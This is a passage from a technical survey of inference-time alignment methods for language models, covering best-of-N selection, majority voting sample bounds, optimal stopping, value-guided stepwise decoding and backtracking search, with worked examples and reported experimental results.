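All three selection rules clearly beat the base model, but the differences between them are small. With 100 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to about 5 percentage points. In one diagnostic, the response with the highest Borda score also beat all the others in 73.8% of the samples, and the equilibrium then consists of that response alone. Most of the gain in these tests therefore comes from selecting with a preference model, and there is little evidence here that computing an equilibrium adds to it.

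In another experiment, the researchers trained a reward model and a preference model from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same HelpSteer2 data. With 128 draws, best-of-N won 64% of comparisons and Best-of-Nash won 68%, against 47% for the base model. Best-of-Nash needed 8,128 comparisons per prompt. The experiment didn't include Borda best-of-N, so the extra 4 points could come from the preference model, the equilibrium or chance.

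The methods also compared well with fine-tuning. On TL;DR, they roughly matched the base model fine-tuned with direct preference optimisation. On HelpSteer2, with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, Best-of-Nash had a win rate of 50.5% and Nash Mirror Descent 52.0%. The base model's win rate was 34.2%, rising to about 41% after one pass of training towards the equilibrium.

Results on TL;DR improved steadily up to N = 64. But Huang and colleagues needed thousands of draws to show the full decline of best-of-N, so 64 may be too few to reveal overoptimisation. The tests also measured win rate against one reference answer per prompt, whereas the theorems concern the strongest possible opponent. Estimating the duality gap would have required searching for responses that people prefer to the method's output.

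## How many samples are needed, and when should sampling stop?

When a question has a short final answer, as a mathematics problem does, several sampled responses usually give the same answer, so selecting one doesn't require a reward model. Majority voting, which some papers call self-consistency, samples N responses and returns the most common final answer.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, compare the number of draws that voting and best-of-N need. (They are a different group from the Huang and colleagues of earlier sections.) Let p(o) be the total probability that the model ends with the answer o, added up over all the reasoning that leads there. If o* is the correct answer, its lead is

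Δ = p(o*) − (the largest p(o) of any wrong answer).

Suppose Δ is positive, so that the correct answer is also the most likely one. To be right with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

- N ≥ 2 · log(1/δ) / Δ² responses for majority voting,
- N ≥ 2 · log(1/δ) / Δ responses for best-of-N, if the correct answer alone gets the highest score.

With Δ = δ = 0.05, that is about 2,400 draws for voting and 120 for best-of-N.

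In voting, each draw changes the correct answer's lead over a given rival by +1, −1 or 0, and by at least Δ on average. After N draws the lead averages at least N·Δ, but chance typically moves it by up to about √N. The lead is reliably positive only if N·Δ is well above √N, so N must be well above 1/Δ². Best-of-N only needs the correct answer to appear once. Since p(o*) is at least Δ, all N draws miss it with probability at most (1 − Δ)^N, which is small once N is a few times 1/Δ.

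The paper also proves that neither rate can improve in the worst case, but the two methods have different worst cases. Voting needs the most draws when two common answers are almost equally likely, while best-of-N needs the most when the correct answer is rare. The table gives the number of draws needed for 95% accuracy in two problems with Δ = 0.05.

| Distribution of answers | Majority voting | Best-of-N, exact score |
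|---|---|---|
| Correct 52.5%, one wrong answer 47.5% | about 1,080 | 5 |
| Correct 5%, wrong answers never repeat | 93 | 59 |

So the ratio between the two methods on a single problem can be far larger or far smaller than the theorem's 20 to 1.

The comparison depends heavily on having an exact score. Huang, Li and colleagues argue that assuming such a score loses no generality, because p(o) itself ranks the correct answer highest. But p(o) is a sum over all possible reasoning, which nobody can compute, and voting already estimates it from samples. If a reward model ranks a wrong answer highest, even a rare one, best-of-N eventually returns that answer as N grows. Voting avoids this problem as long as Δ is positive.

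If a wrong answer is more likely than the correct one, more votes do harm. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) bounds the damage from the other side: if the correct answer has probability p_1 and some wrong answer has a higher probability p_k, voting is right with probability below

exp(−N · (√p_k − √p_1)²).

With probabilities of 30% and 40%, this limit is 49% at N = 100 and less than 0.1% at N = 1,000.

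This happens often when small models face hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested a Qwen and a Llama model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Voting hurt on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Choosing the best number of samples for each question in hindsight would have raised accuracy by 14 to 17 percentage points over a single sample, although the gain was smaller under cross-validation. Two rules meant to capture some of this gain, one based on agreement among the samples and the other on the entropy of the model's predictions, scored within 0.2 points of always voting with 64 samples.

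How well voting works depends on how often the wrong responses agree, as well as on the model's success rate. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) considers a vote among nine responses drawn without replacement from a set of 20, eight of which are correct. The vote is right 98% of the time if the 12 wrong responses all give different answers, but only 20% of the time if they all give the same answer. Developers who record only whether each response was correct can't tell these cases apart.

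### When the model supplies its own score

A model's own probabilities can replace the reward model. In their 2024 paper on self-improvement, Huang and colleagues score each response by its log-likelihood, log π_ref(y | x), and call any shift of probability towards high-scoring responses "sharpening". They reason that recognising a good response may be easier for a model than producing one. Computing the likelihood of a given response is easy, but finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case.

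Best-of-N with this score returns the most likely response whenever the draws include it. If that response has probability p, log(1/δ)/p draws include it with probability at least 1 − δ. The comparator that always returns this response has coverage 1/p, so the number of draws again scales with coverage.

The value of p varies across prompts. Let C̄ be the average of 1/p over prompts. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction ε of prompts have 1/p above C̄/ε, so a fixed budget of (C̄/ε) · log(1/δ) draws per prompt is enough for the rest, but most of those draws are wasted on easy prompts.

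Sampling can stop sooner if the stopping rule uses the likelihoods of the draws. One such rule stops once the number of draws reaches log(1/δ)/q, where q is the highest likelihood among the draws so far. The most likely response has probability p ≥ q, so the rule never stops before log(1/δ)/p draws, which is enough to find that response with probability 1 − δ. If those draws include it, then q = p and the rule stops there. A typical prompt therefore uses about log(1/δ)/p draws, or C̄ · log(1/δ) on average, with no factor of 1/ε. Huang and colleagues prove a matching improvement for training a model on its own best-of-N outputs, where adapting the number of draws to the prompt cuts the total from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε.

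The number of samples needed can still be very large. If each token of a 100-token response has probability 0.9, the whole response has probability 0.00003, and finding it with 95% probability takes about 113,000 samples. Huang and colleagues therefore also analyse the easier goal of finding any response whose log-likelihood is close to the highest.

This score measures a response's likelihood exactly, but likelihood isn't quality. It also differs from the probability of the final answer, which is what voting estimates. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer 60% of the time, through hundreds of different arguments that each have a probability below 1%, and writes one particular wrong response 5% of the time. Voting picks the correct answer, while selecting by likelihood picks the wrong response once it has been drawn. In experiments with seven models and six tasks, Huang and colleagues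 found that selecting the most likely of 50 draws often beat greedy decoding. For Phi-3.5-Mini on MATH, correct responses had noticeably higher likelihoods than incorrect ones.

### Returning several answers

Some uses allow more than one attempt. For example, a programmer can run several candidate programs against tests and keep one that passes. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that draw N responses and return up to k of them, where only the best returned response counts. Regret is then the highest possible true reward minus the expected true reward of that best response.

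The analysis assumes that a single response, y*, has the highest true reward, which is 1. The comparator always returns y*, so its coverage is C* = 1/π_ref(y* | x). The symbol ε_opt denotes the score's error on y*.

Their method, Best-of-Majority, combines voting with scoring. It counts how often each response appears among the N draws, discards those with a frequency below a threshold α, and returns the k survivors with the highest scores. With α = 3/(4C*) and N of at least 16 · C* · log(k·C*/ε_RM²), its regret is at most of order

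ε_opt + √(C* · ε_RM² / k),

apart from logarithmic factors.

The proof is short if the counts are accurate enough. The response y* has a base-model probability of 1/C*, so it survives the threshold, and every other survivor has a probability of at least 1/(4C*). If the method returns y*, the regret is zero. Otherwise, all k returned responses score at least as high as y*, so each one's true reward falls short of 1 by at most ε_opt plus the score's error on that response. Each squared error has a weight of at least 1/(4C*) in ε_RM², so the smallest of the k errors is at most √(4 · C* · ε_RM² / k). This bound depends on the frequency filter, because otherwise the k responses could be so rare that large errors on them would barely raise ε_RM².

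No method can in general do better than this order of regret when C* is at least 2k. Suppose 2k responses each have probability 1/C* and a score of 1. One has a true reward of 1, and the others fall short by √(C* · ε_RM² / (2k)), which keeps the squared error within its limit. The method can't tell them apart, so for some choice of the best response, returning k of them misses it at least half the time. The term ε_opt is unavoidable for a similar reason. If all 2k responses score 1 − ε_opt and only one is better than its score, returning k of them again misses it half the time. Extra attempts therefore reduce the loss from overrating other responses, but not the loss from underrating the best one.

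Voting has no such guarantee, even with an exact score. Suppose the best response scores 1 and has a probability of 20%, while a half-right response scores 0.5 and has a probability of 80%. Voting returns the half-right response, which scores 0.5 less than the best one. Multiplying each count by the score doesn't help, since 0.8 × 0.5 is more than 0.2 × 1. Di and colleagues extend this to returning k answers, with an example in which common but mediocre responses fill all k places.

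For best-of-N, Di and colleagues construct problems with several overrated responses, where returning the k highest-scoring draws has regret of at least order √(N · ε_RM² / k). This bound grows with N until the regret is a constant. When N is near C*, the bound matches the best possible rate, but nobody has proved that best-of-N achieves that rate for k above 1. They conjecture that such a proof may be impossible.

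In the running example, suppose each kind of response is one answer that the model repeats. The good answer has C* = 10, so α is 0.075. With 1,000 draws, the flawed answer never comes close to the threshold, and Best-of-Majority has an expected true reward of 0.898, compared with 0.331 for best-of-1,000. With 100 draws, the good answer falls below the threshold by chance about a fifth of the time, and the expected reward is 0.797, slightly less than the 0.814 for best-of-100.

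Setting α requires estimating how often the model writes the best response, and too high a threshold discards that response. The method also needs answers that repeat. If every draw is a different essay, each has a frequency of 1/N, and any threshold above that removes them all.

Di and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, AceMath-7B-RM. They grouped equivalent answers together and scored each group by its average reward. These are the percentages of problems solved on MATH-500, with 500 draws per problem:

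| Method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 83.6 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| Majority voting | 86.4 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.003 | 86.0 | 89.0 | 90.0 |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.005 | 86.8 | 89.6 | 90.2 |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.015 | 87.4 | 89.4 | 89.8 |

With 500 draws, α = 0.003 removes only the answers that appeared once, but this alone improves on best-of-N by 2.4 points at k = 1. The average for such an answer is a single score, so one lucky score can put it first. The advantage over voting at k = 1 is at most one point, or five problems, which could be due to chance. By k = 10, all the methods are about equal.

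On AIME competition problems, best-of-N tended to get worse as N rose from 100 to 2,000, while Best-of-Majority stayed roughly level and did better than both alternatives from N = 200 onwards. The first version of *Best-of-Majority* (2025) also reports that, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method matched best-of-N on GSM8K and beat it on the other two datasets.

### When another draw is not worth its cost

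All these budgets, except in the likelihood rule, are fixed before any scores are known. But if the third of 40 draws already has an excellent score, the remaining 37 may add very little. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* treats the decision to continue as a Pandora's box problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman introduced in the 1970s. In this problem, a person pays to open boxes with random prizes, one at a time, and may stop at any time and keep the best prize so far. Here, opening a box means drawing a response at a cost of c, and the prize is the response's score. The aim is to maximise the best score minus the total cost.

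If the best score so far is m, one more draw raises it by an average of E[max(r̂ − m, 0)]. This expected gain shrinks as m rises. The best policy is to stop once m reaches the value τ at which the gain equals the cost:

E[max(r̂ − τ, 0)] = c.

Looking one draw ahead is enough to decide whether to stop, because m never falls, so a draw that isn't worth taking now won't be worth taking later.

The same equation sets the cut-off λ in InferenceTimePessimism, with β in place of c. In the running example, c = 0.01 gives τ = 0.802, so the rule returns the first response that is either good or flawed. This takes 9.9 draws on average and gives an expected true reward of 0.891, compared with 0.719 for best-of-10 and at most about 0.86 for any fixed N.

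Computing τ requires knowing the distribution of scores for the prompt. The paper's algorithm instead estimates this distribution as it samples. It keeps an upper confidence bound on τ and stops when the best score exceeds that bound, so uncertainty makes it sample for longer. The additional loss compared with Weitzman's rule comes from runs in which the best score lies between τ and the bound.

For scores with an exponential distribution of mean μ, the paper proves that this loss is at most of order μ, up to logarithmic factors, counting only runs in which the confidence bounds hold. The optimal net payoff is τ = μ · log(μ/c), which is 6.9μ when the cost per draw, c, is a thousandth of μ, so a loss of order μ is not negligible. The theorem's confidence bound is also very conservative. At δ = 0.05, its margin doesn't begin to shrink until about 370 draws.

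The version that the researchers tested uses a less cautious bound and a different measure of value, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly. Raw scores aren't comparable between prompts. The algorithm therefore estimates the score κ that only 1% of responses exceed, and converts a score v into an "acceptance rate",

min(1, 2·e^v / (e^v + e^κ)).

A response that scores at least κ has a rate of 1. The user sets either a cost per draw or a target rate.

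The experiments used 200 prompts, four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and two reward models. For target rates of 0.75 and above, the algorithm needed 15% to 35% fewer draws than a fixed N with the same average acceptance rate. With the same average number of draws as a fixed N, it won more than 54% of comparisons by score for most of the cost settings tested.

Only slightly larger savings than this are possible. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, derive the limit when a response's value is its percentile rank under the base model. The best rule is then the threshold rule that Beirami and colleagues compared with best-of-N, with the threshold at rank 1 − √(2c). If this rule takes n draws on average, the response it returns has an average rank of 1 − 1/(2n). Best-of-N's average rank is N/(N + 1), so the two match when n = (N + 1)/2. Stopping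 early can therefore save at most just under half of the draws (48.75% at N = 40).

### Stopping when people are waiting

Drawing one response at a time saves computation but takes longer. A server can often generate 40 responses in parallel, while 20 responses in sequence take about 20 times as long as one. Jacobson and colleagues therefore allow only two batches. After the first, their method compares the expected gain from a second batch with its cost in draws and in waiting time. If the best response so far has rank u, a second batch of N responses raises the rank by an average of

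N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1).

For 40 more draws, this is 0.029 when u = 0.95 but only 0.002 when u = 0.99.

The time taken by the first batch helps predict the time the second will take, because a busy server is likely to stay busy for a few more seconds. The method therefore accepts a lower-ranked response when the first batch was slow. It estimates u from the first batch's scores, but simple estimates tend to be too high for small batches, which would make it stop too soon. The method corrects for this with a regression fitted on other prompts.

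The tests used stored scores from 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt set, with simulated waiting times. The next table shows how much the method reduced a combined measure of draws and waiting time when it matched the average score rank of best-of-40. The simulated waiting times varied widely, and the first batch's time predicted the second's as well as possible.

| How waiting time depends on batch size | Cost of one second, in draws | Saving if the rule ignores the first batch's time | Saving if it uses that time | The same, with exact ranks |
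|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost for waiting | 0 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 25.0% |
| Not at all | 10 | −0.3% | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| Partly | 10 | −0.5% | 2.6% | 11.3% |
| In proportion | 10 | 10.3% | 14.0% | 28.2% |
| In proportion | 100 | 9.9% | 28.2% | 39.6% |

Adaptive stopping saves almost nothing when a server can run a whole batch in parallel, because a second batch adds a full wait. The savings are large only when larger batches take proportionally longer. In every row, errors in estimating the rank eliminate a good part of the possible saving. The method has not yet been tested on a live server.

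Both stopping methods maximise the reward model's score, so they save draws at equal score, but true quality may differ. Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits the reward model's biases. Early stopping does give some protection against these biases. A fixed-threshold rule with the same average rank as best-of-N takes (N + 1)/2 draws on average and multiplies no response's probability by more than that number, while best-of-N can multiply it by almost N. For large N, the fixed-threshold rule is therefore about half as likely as best-of-N to return a very rare response that the reward model overrates.

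That protection depends on the cost of a draw. In the running example, once the best draw is a good response, another draw raises the score by 0.0001 on average. If a draw costs less than that, sampling continues until a flawed response is drawn, which takes 1,000 draws on average, and the expected true reward is zero.

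## What is gained by scoring partial outputs, and how do errors build up?

Stopping rules reduce the number of draws, but each draw still runs to the end. If a response goes wrong at its tenth token, best-of-N generates the rest before rejecting it. A method that scores partial responses can avoid the bad start. With exact scores, this can reduce the growth in computation with response length from exponential to linear. Errors in learned scores, however, can build up from step to step.

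### The value of a partial response

Suppose the goal is to sample from a target distribution in which each whole response's probability is proportional to its probability under the base model times a weight g(x, y). For the tilted distribution, the weight is exp(r̂(x, y)/β). If a response only has to pass a test, the weight is 1 for responses that pass and 0 for the rest.

Write y_{1:h} for the first h steps of a response, where a step is a token or a block of tokens. The value function is

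V(y_{1:h}) = average of g(x, y) over the base model's completions of y_{1:h}.

Adding up the target's probabilities over all completions shows that the target begins with y_{1:h} with probability π_ref(y_{1:h} | x) · V(y_{1:h}) / V(∅), where V(∅) is the value before the first step. Dividing this by the same expression for h − 1 steps gives

target probability of y_h after y_{1:h−1} = π_ref(y_h | x, y_{1:h−1}) · V(y_{1:h}) / V(y_{1:h−1}).

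A decoder that reweights each next step by its exact value therefore samples whole responses exactly from the target distribution. Suppose a model starts a proof with algebra 80% of the time and with geometry 20% of the time, and that 10% of the algebra proofs and 60% of the geometry proofs are correct. The reweighted probabilities are proportional to 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the decoder starts with geometry 60% of the time, which is also the share of the model's correct proofs that start with geometry.

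### Costs that add instead of multiplying

In the earlier coin example, in which all 20 digits had to be ones, checking each digit reduced the work from about a million whole draws to 40 single-digit draws. Rohatgi and colleagues explain such gaps with two kinds of coverage. Sequence-level coverage is C∞ with the target as comparator, and step-level coverage is the same largest ratio for a single next step. In the coin example, the step-level ratio is 2. Over 20 steps, the ratios multiply to a sequence-level coverage of 2^20, but the two draws needed on average for each digit add up to only 40.

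Blocks of several digits fall between scoring every digit and scoring only whole responses. With blocks of five digits, the ratio per block is 32, so four blocks take 128 block draws on average, or 640 digits. Rejecting whole responses is the case of a single block. Shorter blocks require sampling fewer digits on average, but they need accurate values at more points.

Without a value function, the number of reward checks any algorithm needs must, in general, grow in proportion to the sequence-level coverage. To prove this, Rohatgi and colleagues take a base model that writes digits at random and give reward 1 to a hidden, random set of responses. Suppose the set makes up 1% of the base model's output and the target multiplies the set's weight by 1,000. The target then returns a member of the set about 91% of the time. An algorithm that checks the rewards of 25 responses has at most a 25%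 chance of finding a member. If it finds none, it can't distinguish this problem from one in which every reward is zero, where the right output is a plain draw from the base model.

The value function avoids this limit by supplying information from elsewhere, usually training. In the coin example, the value after a correct first digit is 2^−19, so estimating it from random completions takes about half a million completions per success. Developers usually fit an approximate value function, V̂, by regression on the final weights of many completed samples. Using V̂ at inference reduces total computation only if it generalises to prefixes and prompts that the training samples did not cover.

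### Small errors add up

Rohatgi and colleagues show with a simple example that stepwise sampling can drift far from the target even when V̂ is always within a factor of 1 + ε_V of the true value. The base model writes H letters, each a, b or c with equal probability, and a response is acceptable if it contains no c, so the target writes a and b equally often. A prefix of h letters without a c has true value (2/3)^(H−h). V̂ equals this value unless the latest letter is a, in which case it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε_V.

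The sampler then writes a with probability (1 + ε_V)/(2 + ε_V) instead of ½. This raises the expected number of a's by about ε_V·H/4, while chance typically moves it by only √H/2, one standard deviation. The bias is therefore about ε_V·√H/2 standard deviations, which becomes obvious in long responses. The table shows the effect of a 10% error. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

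| Steps, H | Expected a's, target | Expected a's, sampler | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 523.8 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 0.98 |

No value function with the same relative error can do much worse. At each step, the sampler's probabilities are the target's multiplied by V̂/V and rescaled, which produces a KL divergence of at most ½·log²(1 + ε_V). These divergences add up over H steps. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation distance by √(KL/2), then gives

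total variation distance ≤ ½ · √H · log(1 + ε_V).

(Rohatgi and colleagues state a weaker bound that grows in proportion to H.) To keep the output close to the target, the relative error must therefore shrink like 1/√H as responses get longer.

Every output in this example is acceptable, so a user who wants only one acceptable response loses nothing. But with ε_V = 1 and H = 200, the sampler gives at least half of the target's outputs less than 1/100,000 of their probability under the target. If the best answers are among them, best-of-N on the sampler's outputs is unlikely to find them.

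### When errors do not accumulate

The drift depends on V̂ being inconsistent from one step to the next. A true value function always equals the average of its values at the next step, weighted by the base model's probabilities. If V̂ does too, it is the exact value function for some other final weight, and the sampler draws exactly from that weight's target. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the error then does not grow with H. The calculation above applies once instead of H times, so the total variation distance is at most ½·log(1 + ε_V), or about 0.05 for a 10% error.

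Regression doesn't make V̂ consistent, but we can get a consistent value function from a second, fine-tuned language model π̃ by multiplying the ratios π̃/π_ref over the steps so far. Relatedly, Rafailov and colleagues show that any language model's raw token scores are the optimal values for some reward on tokens. However, sampling with the values from π̃ is the same as sampling from π̃, so this method needs the training that inference-time alignment is meant to avoid.

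Consistent values can also be inaccurate. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) warns that scorers built from such ratios and trained only on final outcomes may rank whole responses well but locate faulty steps unreliably when the format changes. It proposes training the score at every prefix against the final outcome.

### Guidance that comes one step late

A value function can be fairly accurate but give no guidance. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes H random binary digits, and the reward is the fraction of ones. With β = 1/H, the target writes a one about 73% of the time. The approximate value function V̂ lags by one step, giving each prefix the true value of the prefix one digit shorter.

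V̂ is always within a factor of 2 of the true value. But when the decoder compares 0 and 1 as the next digit, V̂ gives both the same value because it does not yet account for that digit. The decoder therefore samples from the base model and earns an average reward of 0.5 instead of 0.73. One step later, V̂ reflects whether the digit was good, but only a decoder that can backtrack could use this information.

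Such lags can arise in training if quality is much harder to judge at some points than at others. Rohatgi and colleagues built a task in which the value at many positions depends on whether a count is odd or even, which is hard for neural networks to learn, while other positions reveal the answer. They also trained value functions on the three-letter task, where forward-only sampling ended up further from the target than a backtracking method, and the gap widened with length.

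### Errors that an average hides

The guarantees for choosing among whole responses needed only good coverage and a small average error on the base model's own responses. But Rohatgi and colleagues show that good step-level coverage is not enough for stepwise sampling.

In a 40-digit version of the example, the base model again writes random digits. The target always starts with 20 zeros, and about half the time it continues with one particular string of 20 digits. V̂ is exact for the first 20 digits but inaccurate afterwards, because it contains no information about that string. Its relative error, averaged over the base model's prefixes, is still at most about one in a million, because the base model hardly ever starts with 20 zeros. But for some choice of the string, any method that relies on V̂ writes it at most about once in a million attempts.

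The step-level ratio in this example never exceeds about 2, but the sequence-level ratio is in the hundreds of billions. Stepwise sampling avoids the many draws that poor sequence-level coverage would otherwise require. Poor coverage still causes another problem, because errors on rare prefixes barely affect the average.

Another weakness of regression is that it minimises the absolute error of V̂ rather than the relative error. If only one string of 40 digits is acceptable, the true value of any prefix of up to 20 digits is at most 2^−20. A value function that returns zero for all of these prefixes is off by less than a millionth, but a decoder using it would have to guess the first 21 digits before it got any guidance.

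### Greedy and beam search can fail with exact values

Many practical methods search for a single high-value response instead of sampling. Greedy search takes the next step with the highest value, and beam search keeps the W best prefixes at each step. Both can miss the best response even if every value is exact, because the prefix with the highest average over completions may not lead to the best completion.

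Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which each response consists of 20 random binary digits. A response that starts with 1 always earns 2^−9, or about 0.002. A response that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten digits are all zeros, and nothing otherwise. The value after a 0 is therefore 2^−10, half the value after a 1, so greedy search starts with 1 and earns 0.002. Beam search also ends up with a response that starts with 1 unless it keeps more than 512 prefixes, because 512 of the ten-digit prefixes start with 1, and all of them have a higher value than any that starts with 0.

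Sampling in proportion to value starts with 0 a third of the time, and following the values from there earns a reward of 1. The average reward is about 0.33, and the best of ten such samples has a 98% chance of earning 1.

Greedy search would succeed if the value of a prefix were the reward of its best completion instead of an average. As β falls, the exponential weights of the tilted distribution move the value toward that best reward, but β may have to be very small. In a variant of the example where the safe choice earns ½, beam search at β = 0.08 misses the reward of 1 unless it keeps more than 512 prefixes. These are worst cases, however, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a simple beam search clearly improved the output of a model trained with direct preference optimisation.

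### Reward models applied to fragments

Some token-level methods do not estimate values. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) scores unfinished responses with a reward model trained on pairs of complete ones. It applies the earlier reweighting formula for reward-guided search, with weight w on the score, to the k most likely next tokens, then picks the top token or samples one.

This raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 rated the guided response as better or equal in 64.33% of comparisons. The average reward rose with w up to a point and then fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect it fell because a large w favours short-term reward. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) still uses the method as a baseline.

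Training a reward model on complete responses does not determine how it scores fragments. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model can fit all the training comparisons perfectly and still give fragments arbitrary scores. For example, it could score every fragment as zero and give a meaningful score only at the last token, in which case guided decoding would be identical to ordinary decoding until that token.

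Actual reward models are more informative than this. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) compared partial and final scores on 50 prompts and found a correlation of 0.51 after the first block of tokens and 0.97 after the third. But later fragments share more text with the final response, which automatically raises the correlation. The correlation is also weakest for the early choices, which a forward-only decoder can't revise.

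A direct remedy is to train on fragments. In the 2024 paper, Rashid and colleagues cut both responses in each training pair to the same length and label the fragment of the preferred response as preferred. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) keeps a pair of fragments only if a reward model trained on complete responses also scores the preferred response's fragment higher.

On a summarisation task, training on fragments raised the average reward from 1.57 for ARGS to 2.36, about level with best-of-10 at 2.2. Best-of-10 did much better on dialogue (0.17 against −0.88) and on general instructions (1.15 against 0.21). For the 7-billion-parameter dialogue model, guidance took about 1.5 times as much computation as an ordinary response, while best-of-10 took 10 times as much.

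### Scoring a fragment by its best completion

When partial responses inherit their labels from complete ones, the labels depend on which completions are in the data. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the best response beats a rival, but two other responses with the same opening lose to that rival. The best response's opening then has one win and two losses, so the trained model scores the rival's opening higher.

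A similar objection applies to controlled decoding, an earlier method that scores a fragment by its average reward over the base model's completions. If one opening leads to rewards of 6 and −6 with equal probability and another always leads to 4, the averages are 0 and 4, so the method scores the second opening higher even though the first can lead to the best response.

Their method, FaRMA, instead trains the score of a fragment to equal the highest score among its one-token extensions:

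V(y_{1:h}) = max over y_{h+1} of V(y_{1:h+1}).

Applying this condition repeatedly gives each fragment the score of its best completion. Training alternates between enforcing the condition and learning from the usual comparisons of complete responses. Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, no fragment scores higher than one that leads to the best response. The network also scores every possible next token in one call, whereas ARGS needs a separate call for each candidate.

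On 100 summaries written with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the results were as follows, with standard errors of 0.15 to 0.19 on the rewards.

| Method | Average reward | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.98 | 2 minutes |
| Controlled decoding | 1.15 | 29 minutes |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 32 minutes |
| Trained on fragments | 1.56 | 31 minutes |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 5 minutes |
| Direct preference optimisation | 2.08 | 2 minutes |

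The gain in speed is clear. The rewards come from a separate reward model rather than people, and the paper doesn't test best-of-N, which had won two of the three comparisons in 2024.

Rashid and colleagues argue that a value function should not depend on the base model, since the goal is to improve on that model. This is right for finding the highest-scoring response but wrong for sampling from a tilted distribution, where the exact value is an average over the base model's completions. If β is small, the exponential weights already favor the opening in their example that can lead to a reward of 6. With β = 1, its value is about 202, compared with 55 for the other opening.

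Scoring a partial output by its best completion also removes the protection that averaging gives against an imperfect reward model. In the running example, the highest-scoring response is flawed. Greedy search with exact best-completion values returns a flawed response every time, so its expected true reward is zero. Best-of-N approaches that rate only as the number of draws grows without bound, while exact stepwise sampling from the tilted distribution with β = 0.1 returns a flawed response 2.5% of the time.

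## Which search procedures keep a guarantee when partial scores are imperfect?

Unlike forward-only sampling, backtracking and sequential Monte Carlo methods can use later values to correct earlier choices. Backtracking deletes steps from a single response, while sequential Monte Carlo keeps many partial responses and replaces weak ones with copies of strong ones. Both can sample accurately even if V̂ is wrong by a constant factor at every length.

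As before, the target distribution gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · g(x, y). Most of the theorems assume that the procedure can compute the final weight g exactly. For the tilted distribution, this means it can compute the score r̂, which may still be a poor measure of quality.

### A walk that can delete steps

VGB, the backtracking method of Rohatgi and colleagues, is a random walk on the tree of partial responses. From y_{1:h}, it chooses among the possible moves with these weights:

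- V̂(y_{1:h}) for deleting the last step,
- π_ref(y_{h+1} | x, y_{1:h}) · V̂(y_{1:h+1}) for adding the step y_{h+1}.

The weights for adding steps are the same as in forward-only sampling. At each turn, the walk stays where it is with probability 1/2. Without these pauses, it would alternate between odd and even lengths and never settle into a fixed distribution.

In the earlier proof example, the base model starts with algebra 80% of the time and with geometry otherwise. The true values are 0.1 for algebra and 0.6 for geometry, and the target is 40% algebra and 60% geometry. Suppose V̂ is right about geometry but gives algebra a value of 0.3. Forward-only sampling then starts with algebra two thirds of the time. VGB does too, but after an algebra opening, deleting has a weight of 0.3 and the correct endings have a total weight of 0.1, so VGB deletes the opening three times out of four. After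 a geometry opening, both weights are 0.6, so it deletes the opening only half the time.

We can see why this restores the target by giving the link between y_{1:h} and the prefix one step shorter the weight π_ref(y_{1:h} | x) · V̂(y_{1:h}). Multiplying the weights of all the moves from y_{1:h} by π_ref(y_{1:h} | x) gives these link weights, so the walk picks links in proportion to their weight. In the long run, the walk spends time at each point in proportion to the total weight of the links that meet there. A finished response has only one link, with weight π_ref(y | x) · g(x, y), which is the target. Errors in V̂ therefore change how long the walk spends on partial responses, but not the proportions among finished ones. In the example, the links to correct proofs have weights of 0.08 for algebra and 0.12 for geometry, which gives the right split of 40 to 60.

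Errors also affect how quickly the walk settles. The walk can leave the part of the tree below a given prefix only through the link above it. If V̂ is always within a factor of 1 + ε_V of the true value, the links at each length below the prefix have a total weight of at most (1 + ε_V)² times that one link. The chance of leaving on any turn is therefore at least of order 1/(H · (1 + ε_V)²). The time to settle is at most about the inverse square of this chance, which gives

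number of turns ≈ H² · (1 + ε_V)⁴ · log(1/δ),

up to further logarithmic factors, for a total variation distance of at most δ from the target. The argument closely follows one that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 for a special case of this walk, which they used to turn approximate counts of a problem's solutions into random samples of those solutions.

The distance applies to runs that end on a finished response. With exact values, the total link weight is the same at every length, so the walk spends only 1/(2H) of its time at finished responses. The user therefore has to repeat the run about H times, for a total of order H³ turns. Making the walk stay longer at finished responses reduces this to order H². Each turn requires the values of all possible next tokens if a step is a single token, or a number of draws proportional to step-level coverage if a step is a longer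 block.

VGB takes many more steps than forward-only sampling, but it can reach any accuracy even if the value error does not shrink as responses get longer. It also works with the value function that lags one digit behind. In the middle of a response, it deletes the last digit on about 65% of its moves if that digit is a 0 and on about 41% if it is a 1.

### Values that are accurate only on average

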